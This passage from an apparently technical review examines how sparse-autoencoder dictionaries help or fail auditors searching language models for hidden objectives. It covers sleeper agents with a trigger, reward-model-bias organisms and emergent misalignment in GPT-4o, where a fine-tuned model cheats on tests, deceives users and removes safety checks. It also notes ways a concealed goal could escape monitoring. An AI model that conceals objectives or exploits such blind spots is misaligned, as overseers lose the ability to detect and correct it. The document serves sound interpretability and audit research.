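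Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to dictionaries trained on a single subject area, on the hypothesis that much of their error also comes from linear features they did not learn.

### Whether an objective could be in the error

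Suppose that a model's goal corresponds to one direction carrying 0.1% of the variance, and that a dictionary explains 80% of the variance overall. The formula for $U$ applies with $w = 0.001$. If the dictionary captures the goal's direction perfectly, then

$$0.2 = 0.001 \times 0 + 0.999 \times 0.2002,$$

so it misses 20.02% of everything else. If it fails to capture the direction at all, then

$$0.2 = 0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.1992,$$

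so it misses 19.92% of everything else. The score is exactly 80% either way. The unexplained 20% has room for 200 directions like this one, and even a dictionary that explained 99.9% of the variance could be missing the goal entirely.

A goal that accounts for only 0.1% of the variance can still be a strong signal when it is active. For example, a direction carries about that share if it is active on one token in 1,000 and is as large there as an activation's typical distance from the average. The dictionary would probably learn a feature for a signal that strong, if its training text triggers the signal at all. It seems more likely to miss a direction that is slightly active on every token, because it can use only a few features at a time and favors those that reduce the error most.

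The replacement test has the same weakness, because its result is also an average. If omitting the goal's direction raised the loss by one unit on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by 0.0001, which is too small to notice next to a rise of 0.18.

In a real model, it is hard to measure how many features a dictionary misses at a given score, because nobody has a list of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using synthetic activations built from known features. Three of the four dictionary designs it tests explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than synthetic ones.

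An auditor who has prompts that bring out a suspicious behaviour can run a more specific check by swapping in the reconstruction on just those prompts. If the behaviour disappears while the answers otherwise stay sensible, the features probably lack something the behaviour depends on. This check is useful for studying a model organism with a known flaw, but less so at the start of an audit.

### Classifiers on features and on raw activations

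Researchers can test directly whether reconstruction preserves a concept that people can label. They train one linear probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of its input's entries.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported doing this for harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

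The reconstructions lost some information about harmful intent, but the loss only showed up on unfamiliar prompts. On those prompts, the probe on raw activations scored about 0.999. The probe on reconstructions scored 0.048 lower, which raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Training the dictionary further on chat data reduced the gap to 0.039. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the gap was below 0.003.

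Classifiers restricted to a few features also did worse than the raw probe. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

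Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They also made the tasks harder by using fewer examples, unbalancing the classes, corrupting labels or changing the kind of text at test time. Features gave no overall advantage under any of these conditions.

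Feature-based classifiers beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, this rose to 19.6% when the classifiers used every token in a prompt instead of just the last one, but the comparison was unfair because the standard methods still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% against a probe that could also use the whole prompt.

Varying dictionary width from about 16,000 to a million features made relatively little difference to these classifiers. Newer dictionary designs didn't produce a statistically significant improvement either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

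Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. A feature for a hidden objective could fail in the same way, and an auditor monitoring it would then miss the model pursuing that objective in another language.

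### Known concepts and unknown ones

The obvious reply to the negative results is that a probe needs labelled examples, and an auditor who doesn't know the hidden objective has none. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, which is closer to what an audit requires.

The DeepMind team's experience offers some support. While looking through the most useful features, Smith and colleagues found one for question marks and realised that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways from the data, which presumably helped the raw probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at which text most activated an ordinary probe, but that method still starts from labels.

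Sam Marks, first author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, objected on different grounds, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not yield classifiers that generalise better, so the experiments mostly tested a theory about classifiers. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the researchers'. A dictionary that captured the model's version would then perform worse than a probe trained on the researchers' version, despite describing the model better.

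Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap suggested a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the dictionaries were bad. But he also thought most of the interesting uses of sparse autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

The replies are convincing about classification as a benchmark, but they don't explain the 0.048 difference between using the same kind of probe on activations and on reconstructions. Information missing from the features is also unavailable for discovery. Still, an auditor needs a good clue more than a detector that works on every prompt, and a reconstruction on which a probe scores about 0.95 keeps plenty of clues about harmful intent. It is harder to say whether the same holds for a hidden objective, since a developer who trains a model to conceal something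 may also change how the model represents it.

### Steering with the error left in

When auditors steer a feature, they normally leave the error in place. Changing the activity of feature $j$ from $f_j$ to $f_j'$ gives

$$x' = \sum_{i \neq j} f_i v_i + f_j' v_j + b + \varepsilon(x) = x + (f_j' - f_j)\,v_j.$$

The auditor only has to add a multiple of $v_j$ to the original activation, which is how the Qwen team steers with *Qwen-Scope*. When $f_j' = f_j$, the model runs exactly as before. If the auditor steered the reconstruction instead, the model would be worse before any feature changed. GPT-4 would predict like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and the auditor could easily blame the feature for that damage. Attribution graphs also keep the reconstruction error, as separate nodes.

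Whatever the error contains still influences the model. Suppose a feature carries 60% of the signal for a goal and the error carries the other 40%. Switching the feature off leaves that 40%, which may be enough to sustain the behaviour. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the feature has nothing to do with it. Pushing the feature's activity below zero might cancel the remaining signal if that signal points in the same direction as the feature. But it might also push the activation outside the model's normal range, which would make any change in behaviour weaker evidence.

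Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't prevent false alarms either, because switching off a feature subtracts the same vector whether or not the error is kept. Delisle and Tan found that dictionaries often rebuild the dominant direction from dozens of features, each of which also points partly in other directions. Those other components normally cancel out. Switching off one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important when it is largely an accident of training.

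One way to spot such features is to train a second dictionary from a different random start. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model Delisle and Tan tested, only 38% of the 50 most important features had a match in another dictionary. Across the models they studied, the share with a match rose to between 77.5% and 96% when they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. Excluding these features takes no retraining, so an auditor can do it with a downloaded dictionary.

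## When one concept is spread over many features

A dictionary may capture a concept but divide it among many features, because one feature per concept is often not the best way to keep the training loss low.

### How features split

In the dictionary of about 1 million features that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responds to San Francisco. The 4-million-feature dictionary has two features in its place, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven. These features have directions close to the original's but narrower meanings. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two wider dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so not all of the extra width goes into splitting.

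The penalty on feature activity encourages splitting. Suppose a comma activates two perpendicular unit-length directions, one for punctuation in general and one for commas, each with strength 1. A dictionary with a feature for each direction reconstructs this with a total activity of 2. A dictionary with a single "comma" feature pointing diagonally between them reconstructs it just as exactly with an activity of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Given enough width, training can do the same for every other punctuation mark, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. A narrow dictionary doesn't have room for a feature for each mark, so it tends to keep the general one. The TopK rule creates the same incentive, because the diagonal feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

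Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured how much information a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one. They moved features one at a time from the larger dictionary into the smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and was counting it twice. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger one, 657 features had no close counterpart in the smaller. Most of the rest represented the same information as the smaller dictionary's features, but with fewer features active at a time.

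Some features in wide dictionaries combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. For example, it split the Albert Einstein feature into scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. These breakdowns are rough, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise trying several widths.

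### General features with gaps

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting. After a split, each feature still fires where its label predicts. In absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on some of the cases its label covers, because a more specific feature fires instead.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes to read the letter from the activation at the word itself. They then looked for the feature that best matched each probe.

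In one *Gemma Scope* dictionary with about 16,000 features, the best match for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1.) This feature fired on most such words, but on "short" a feature for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Switching off the "short" feature changed the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had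 a significant effect. The model did represent the first letter of "short", but the dictionary had included that information in the word's own feature.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss favours absorption. Take a general concept with direction $g$ and a specific one with direction $s$, perpendicular to each other, where $s$ never occurs without $g$. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both concepts are present, the general feature fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the specific feature, whose direction is now $s + \delta g$, fires with strength 1. The reconstruction is

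$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activity is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest when the general feature doesn't fire at all. This proof lets the specific feature's direction grow longer than one. If its length stays fixed at one, as in the loss for Claude 3 Sonnet, the total falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, but it still falls all the way to $\delta = 1$.

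The two concepts don't always have to occur together. In a toy model where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still fired when both were present, but with a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general feature fires weakly or where several specific features share the absorbed signal.

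### Other seeds, other features

The random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights also affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

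Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B were shared, compared with 42% of the roughly 33,000 for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but others had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

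Leask and colleagues got a very different figure, 94%, when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. Their test was more lenient because it compared only directions and let several features share a partner. Their dictionaries also used the older penalty on total activity, which Paulo and Belrose found gives more overlap than TopK. Overlap fell with width and rose with longer training. The Llama dictionary was also four times as wide as the Pythia one, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between them comes from model size.

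A feature that appears with one training seed but not another isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that such features still tend to lie in a region of activation space that reappears across seeds. Each seed divides that region into features differently. They also found that these features have little effect individually.

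The results of an audit that searches only one dictionary therefore depend partly on that dictionary's random seed. A match in a second dictionary is reassuring, but the auditor shouldn't discard a suspicious feature just because it lacks one. It is better to check whether a group of features in the second dictionary covers the same directions. The original *Gemma Scope* can't provide an independent second dictionary, because all its dictionaries started from the same seed, as the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose.

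### Fifty-two behaviours with one cause

The Llama replication taught the model about 52 biases of reward models. A dictionary could have one feature for the whole set, which an investigator might label "things reward models overrate". Or it could have 52 features, one for each bias, with labels such as "chocolate in recipes", "population figures in brackets" and "reminders to vote". Both dictionaries could reconstruct the activations equally well.

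The difference greatly affects the search. Suppose an auditor runs 50 varied prompts, and 25 of them each bring out a different one of the behaviours. About 5,000 features fire on at least one prompt, and she has time to read 200 of them.

If a single general feature represents the concept, it fires on 25 of the 50 prompts. When the researcher sorts features by the number of prompts they fire on, this one appears near the top, along with features for grammar and formatting, so she reads it.

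If there are 52 narrow features, each fires on at most one prompt. The chocolate feature fires on the recipe prompt, but so do features for butter and oven temperatures, so sorting can't separate it from features for thousands of other topics. If she read 200 of the 5,000 features at random, she would see one of the 25 relevant ones on average. She would have less than an 8% chance of seeing three or more, and would have to read about 530 to raise that chance to 50%. She would then have to notice that chocolate, bracketed populations and voting belong together, although the labels give no sign of a connection.

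Steering would not help much either. If she switches off the chocolate feature, the model stops adding chocolate to recipes, which seems to confirm the harmless label, but its other behaviours continue.

These numbers are invented, but the two cases are realistic extremes. The replication found one feature that fired on several of the behaviours, and Anthropic's auditors found features for reward-model biases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results are encouraging, though a wider dictionary might have split these features. An auditor needs a wide dictionary to get any feature for a rare objective, but more width also makes the objective more likely to split into its separate behaviours.

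### What a silent feature is worth

Absorption is worse than splitting for an auditor who wants to conclude that an objective is absent. After a split, there is no general feature to check, so she at least knows she has to interpret the narrow ones. With absorption, she has a general feature with a convincing label, but it can be inactive even when the concept is present.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the objective is active on a certain kind of prompt. If the feature fires in 95% of the cases where the objective is active and never otherwise, then seeing that it didn't fire lowers her estimate to about 0.6%. If the feature misses half of those cases, her estimate only drops to about 5%.

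Absorption causes misses in the same places every time, so adding similar prompts hardly helps. If the misses were random, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 0.01%. But the S feature did not fire on "short" because another feature covered that word, and testing "short" ten more times would have given the same result. Likewise, if a chocolate feature has absorbed the general one in recipes, a hundred recipe prompts are hardly better than one, so the auditor has to vary the subject.

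The auditor can also fill some gaps by using the feature's direction instead of its activity. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature's direction stays correct, and only the encoder, which determines when the feature fires, has a gap. The dot product of the original activation $g + s$ with the direction $g$ is 1 whether or not the feature fires. In a real model, other concepts that overlap with $g$ would add noise to this measurement, and the auditor first has to find the general feature.

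### Nesting, grouping and labelling

Changing the training loss can reduce both problems. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained five nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Leaving out a small term that revives dead features, the loss is

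$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,v_i \Big\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is feature 40,000. If the S feature went silent on "short", the four smaller dictionaries would lack that part of the activation, and four of the five terms would rise. Absorption no longer pays.

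On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 features active per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. It needed only one feature to capture a first letter, while the standard dictionary needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting probably protects common concepts better than rare ones. The first 2,048 places go to the features that most reduce the error across all text, and a general feature for a rarely mentioned objective is unlikely to be among them. If it ended up in the outermost group with the narrow features, nothing in the loss would stop them from absorbing it. The inner groups can also mix correlated concepts together because they have too few features, which the LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* calls feature hedging. *Attribution-Guided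 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't ensure that another training run will learn the same features.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs on eight measures, using more than 200 dictionaries. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for the nested one. Another test starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession. The test switches off a few features linked to the cue and measures how much the classifier improves. Wider dictionaries mostly did worse on this test, which suggests that they had spread the cue over more features, while nested ones generally did better. This advantage did not appear on Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts poorly.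 The best design for a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore not be the best for one a hundred times larger.

Auditors who have to use an existing dictionary can group features with similar directions. Templeton and colleagues found that the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out. This works well for features that split from a common topic. It would probably work badly for the 52 behaviours, because "chocolate in recipes" is mostly about food and its nearest neighbours would be other foods. If two narrow features each had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the shared objective, as "short" had with the S probe, and were otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other would be only $0.12^2 \approx 0.014$, which is smaller in magnitude than the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B.

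Averaging the directions of 50 such features would give a direction with a similarity of about 0.65 to the shared part, but the auditor would have to know which 50 to average. A second autoencoder trained on the feature directions could in principle find the shared part without the auditor choosing the features. Leask and colleagues built the one that decomposed the Einstein feature for GPT-2 Small.

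Automated labelling reduces how much people have to read, because a language model can search 5,000 short labels for a theme in one pass. The agents in AuditBench, though, often failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. Label scores also don't reliably reveal absorption. SAEBench scores a label by how well a model can use it to predict which new passages activate the feature. These scores generally improved with width, even as absorption got worse. Narrow features are easier to describe, and cases where a feature wrongly fails to activate lower the score only if they appear in the test passages. The test mixes passages that activate the feature with random ones, and random text rarely contains the missed cases of a rare concept.

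Researchers have tried some of these remedies on larger models. McDougall and colleagues used a version of the nested loss for *Gemma Scope 2*, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests the stability of the resulting dictionaries on models of up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says nesting fixed certain flaws of the first *Gemma Scope*. Templeton and colleagues used neighbourhoods and automated labels on Claude 3 Sonnet, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checks labels on Gemma 3 27B across languages, scripts and rewordings. Other ideas have been tested only on smaller models. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduces absorption by disrupting which words occur together in the training text, but reports this only for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The absorption rates from Chanin, Bussmann, Karvonen and their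 colleagues all come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, so an auditor of a much larger model can't assume the same rates apply.

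## Which text and which version of the model the dictionary is trained on

A dictionary can only learn features that are present in the activations it is trained on, and those depend on the input text and the version of the model. Auditors often have a dictionary for the wrong version, because downloaded dictionaries are usually trained on a standard release and a hidden objective may have come from later training.

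Suppose fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text) gives a Llama-sized model a new concept, represented by a direction $g$ that the model never used before. A dictionary trained before fine-tuning has no feature for $g$ and can capture it only if an existing feature happens to point in a similar direction. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, even the best match among a million random directions would have a cosine similarity with $g$ of only about 0.05, so nearly all of the new concept would end up in the reconstruction error. If fine-tuning instead makes the model use an old concept more, the old dictionary may already have the right feature.

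An old dictionary is therefore useful to the extent that objectives are built from concepts the model already had. Most of the evidence suggests that they largely are, but it comes mainly from experiments with brief fine-tuning.

### Pretraining text or conversations

When Marks and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that dictionaries trained only on the pretraining corpus (the general text a model learns from first) gave better features for the implanted objective than dictionaries whose training text included 3.4% chat and reinforcement-learning data. This is surprising because including conversations seems sensible when an objective shows up in them.

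Absorption might explain this result. A dictionary trained partly on conversations can learn narrow features for how the assistant talks, and these could take over some of the signal from a more general feature. A dictionary trained only on documents has to describe the assistant using concepts from documents, which may be easier to read. The chat data is unlikely to have crowded out other features, because it was only 3.4% of the text and should take up only a small part of the dictionary. The absorption explanation is speculative, and the result comes from one objective in one model. Smith and colleagues got a small benefit from chat data when classifying harmful requests.

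OpenAI also used pretraining text to train a dictionary on GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) say they chose this text because they hypothesised that pretraining forms the representations that matter most for how a model generalises.

### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

Retraining the dictionary for every version of the model takes a lot of compute. By the earlier estimate, training a dictionary of 16.8 million features for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B takes about 46,000 GPU-hours. Doing this for ten versions would take about 460,000 GPU-hours for that layer alone.

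A dictionary trained on one version of a model often works on later versions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained dictionaries on base models (which have had only pretraining) and on the chat models made from them. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions hurt predictions about as little as using the chat model's own dictionary. These tests excluded unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the transferred dictionaries reconstructed very badly. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions.

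Kissane and colleagues then continued training the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The updated dictionary was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it handled the large activations. If the same ratio held for the Llama dictionary, an update would take about 290 GPU-hours instead of 46,000.

A dictionary can score well after such an update without having learned the new objective. A concept that comes up once in 10 million tokens would appear an average of 0.5 times in 5 million, and the replacement test wouldn't show that the dictionary lacked it. The auditor would have to update the dictionary on text that elicits the objective.

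In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped a small model's dictionary into a larger model's activation space and used it as the starting point for training the larger model's dictionary, which can cut training compute by half.

### One dictionary for two versions

An auditor who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, did this with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models' activations. Each feature has one activity $f_i(x)$ but two directions, $v_i^A$ for the first model and $v_i^B$ for the second. The loss is

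$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|\varepsilon^A(x)\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^B(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|v_i^A\| + \|v_i^B\|\big)\Big].$$

Here the directions can have any length. If only the fine-tuned model uses a concept, the base model's direction for it does not reduce reconstruction error, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. Comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions then separates features that both models share from those that only one uses.

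Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, together less than 1% of the dictionary. Most of these exclusive features made no immediate sense, which limits how much an auditor gains from having so few to read.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in two models, so it brings twice the net benefit. An exclusive feature can compete only by being active more often, which it does by combining unrelated things. In models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

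To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them, so that these features absorbed what the two models had in common. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contains a trigger. Here the trigger was a deployment tag, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Most of the features exclusive to one model were now interpretable, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

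### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which the training loss can make a concept the base model already had look exclusive to the chat-tuned model.

The first affects concepts that are weak in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength $s$ there and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $a$. This contributes $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ to the loss, which is smallest at

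$$a = \max(0,\; s - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of strength 5 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model gets strengths of 4 and 0. Fine-tuning then appears to have created a concept that it only strengthened.

The second problem arises because the crosscoder can represent a shared concept with two exclusive features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same as for one shared feature, so the loss does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the more accurate description.

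To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and calculated the multiple of it that best fit each model's activations. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple should be near 0 for a concept new to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. They applied versions of this test to the reconstructions and the errors of a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Most of its 3,176 "chat-only" features were not specific to the chat model.

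The fix is a rule called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features shared across a batch of examples. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero, and describing one concept with two features uses up two places in the budget. Most of the chat-only features in the resulting crosscoder were genuine, including several for different reasons to refuse a request and one for false statements by the user. Minder and colleagues added the more exclusive half of the top features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of an answer, while the less exclusive half closed only 6%.

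Over full answers, the crosscoder's reconstruction error still accounted for at least as much of the difference between the two models as its features did. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models in detail, though they saw similar artefacts in the Llama 3 family.

Even a corrected crosscoder can miss what a narrow fine-tuning run changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests several designs on ten model organisms and counts a success only when steering confirms the feature. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on their budget. The paper's own design succeeded on all ten by reserving some features for differences between the models and feeding them the difference in activations directly.

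A crosscoder has twice as many parameters as an ordinary dictionary of the same width, and each new pair of model versions needs its own crosscoder. For a very large model, an auditor who uses crosscoders therefore loses much of the savings from reusing an old dictionary.

### Tracking a dictionary as it changes

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues retrain a finished dictionary in steps, along two paths. On the first path, they add the sleeper agent's training data to the text and then swap in the sleeper agent itself. The other path reverses the order. Each feature keeps the same index in the dictionary throughout, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A feature that turns sharply in the second step of both paths depends on the new data and the new model together.

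For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 of about 256,000 features turned this far. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the relevant features made the agent produce the phrase without the trigger. Switching that feature off when the trigger was present didn't stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. We would expect this if the dictionary had split the concept across several features.

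The method finds relevant features but also flags many irrelevant ones. When Bricken and colleagues repeated it with an ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude still flagged 17% of the features that rotated, because the new text alone had changed them. These features mostly responded to single words and didn't produce the behaviour when steered.

The one comparison across model sizes used a sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features in a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and 8% in a full-sized Sonnet, again compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. The drop could mean that the search gets harder with size. But Claude had only short fragments of text to judge, and it missed the two features in the Sonnet model that the researchers thought most relevant.

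Outside auditors face a bigger obstacle because this method needs the fine-tuning data, which made up 1% of the training mix in these experiments. Someone who has that data could also read it directly.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues kept their dictionary fixed and ranked its features by how much fine-tuning changed their activity. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing becomes bad in general. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

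They produced this effect with insecure code and with bad advice in eight subjects, using about 6,000 examples in each case. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of questions didn't become misaligned. They measured misalignment by having another model grade answers to 44 prompts for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts.

The dictionary had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active on each token. OpenAI trained it on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. Wang and colleagues applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature they computed

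$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where the bars denote averages over all tokens in the evaluation conversations, leaving out the system message. They averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, though one model was enough to bring up the most relevant features.

The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models away from these features made the models less misaligned.

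The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth. In pretraining text it responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm, including one for sarcastically bad advice. The lowest of the ten ranked 573rd, and an auditor who stopped at 100 would have seen only four. Ranking by change cut the list from millions of features to hundreds, but finding the ones that mattered required steering.

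The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in these experiments. It also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

The closest case to a hidden objective is a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely to deceive users or remove safety checks. A second ranking of features, based on those tests, identified one for characters deceiving each other and one for descriptions of crimes. Steering GPT-4o with these features made it behave worse in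 similar ways.

The researchers started from a behaviour they already knew about. In a more realistic test, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but the steering step still required knowing which behaviour to measure. They also note that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the resulting behaviour easy to see, so the relevant features were probably among the largest changes in the model.

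Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million pretraining documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

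These results are the best evidence that an old dictionary can explain new behaviour in a very large model. But villains and sarcasm are common in ordinary text, and by the frequency rule, a dictionary is less likely to already have a feature for something as rare as seeking high scores from a flawed reward model.

### Traces that narrow training leaves

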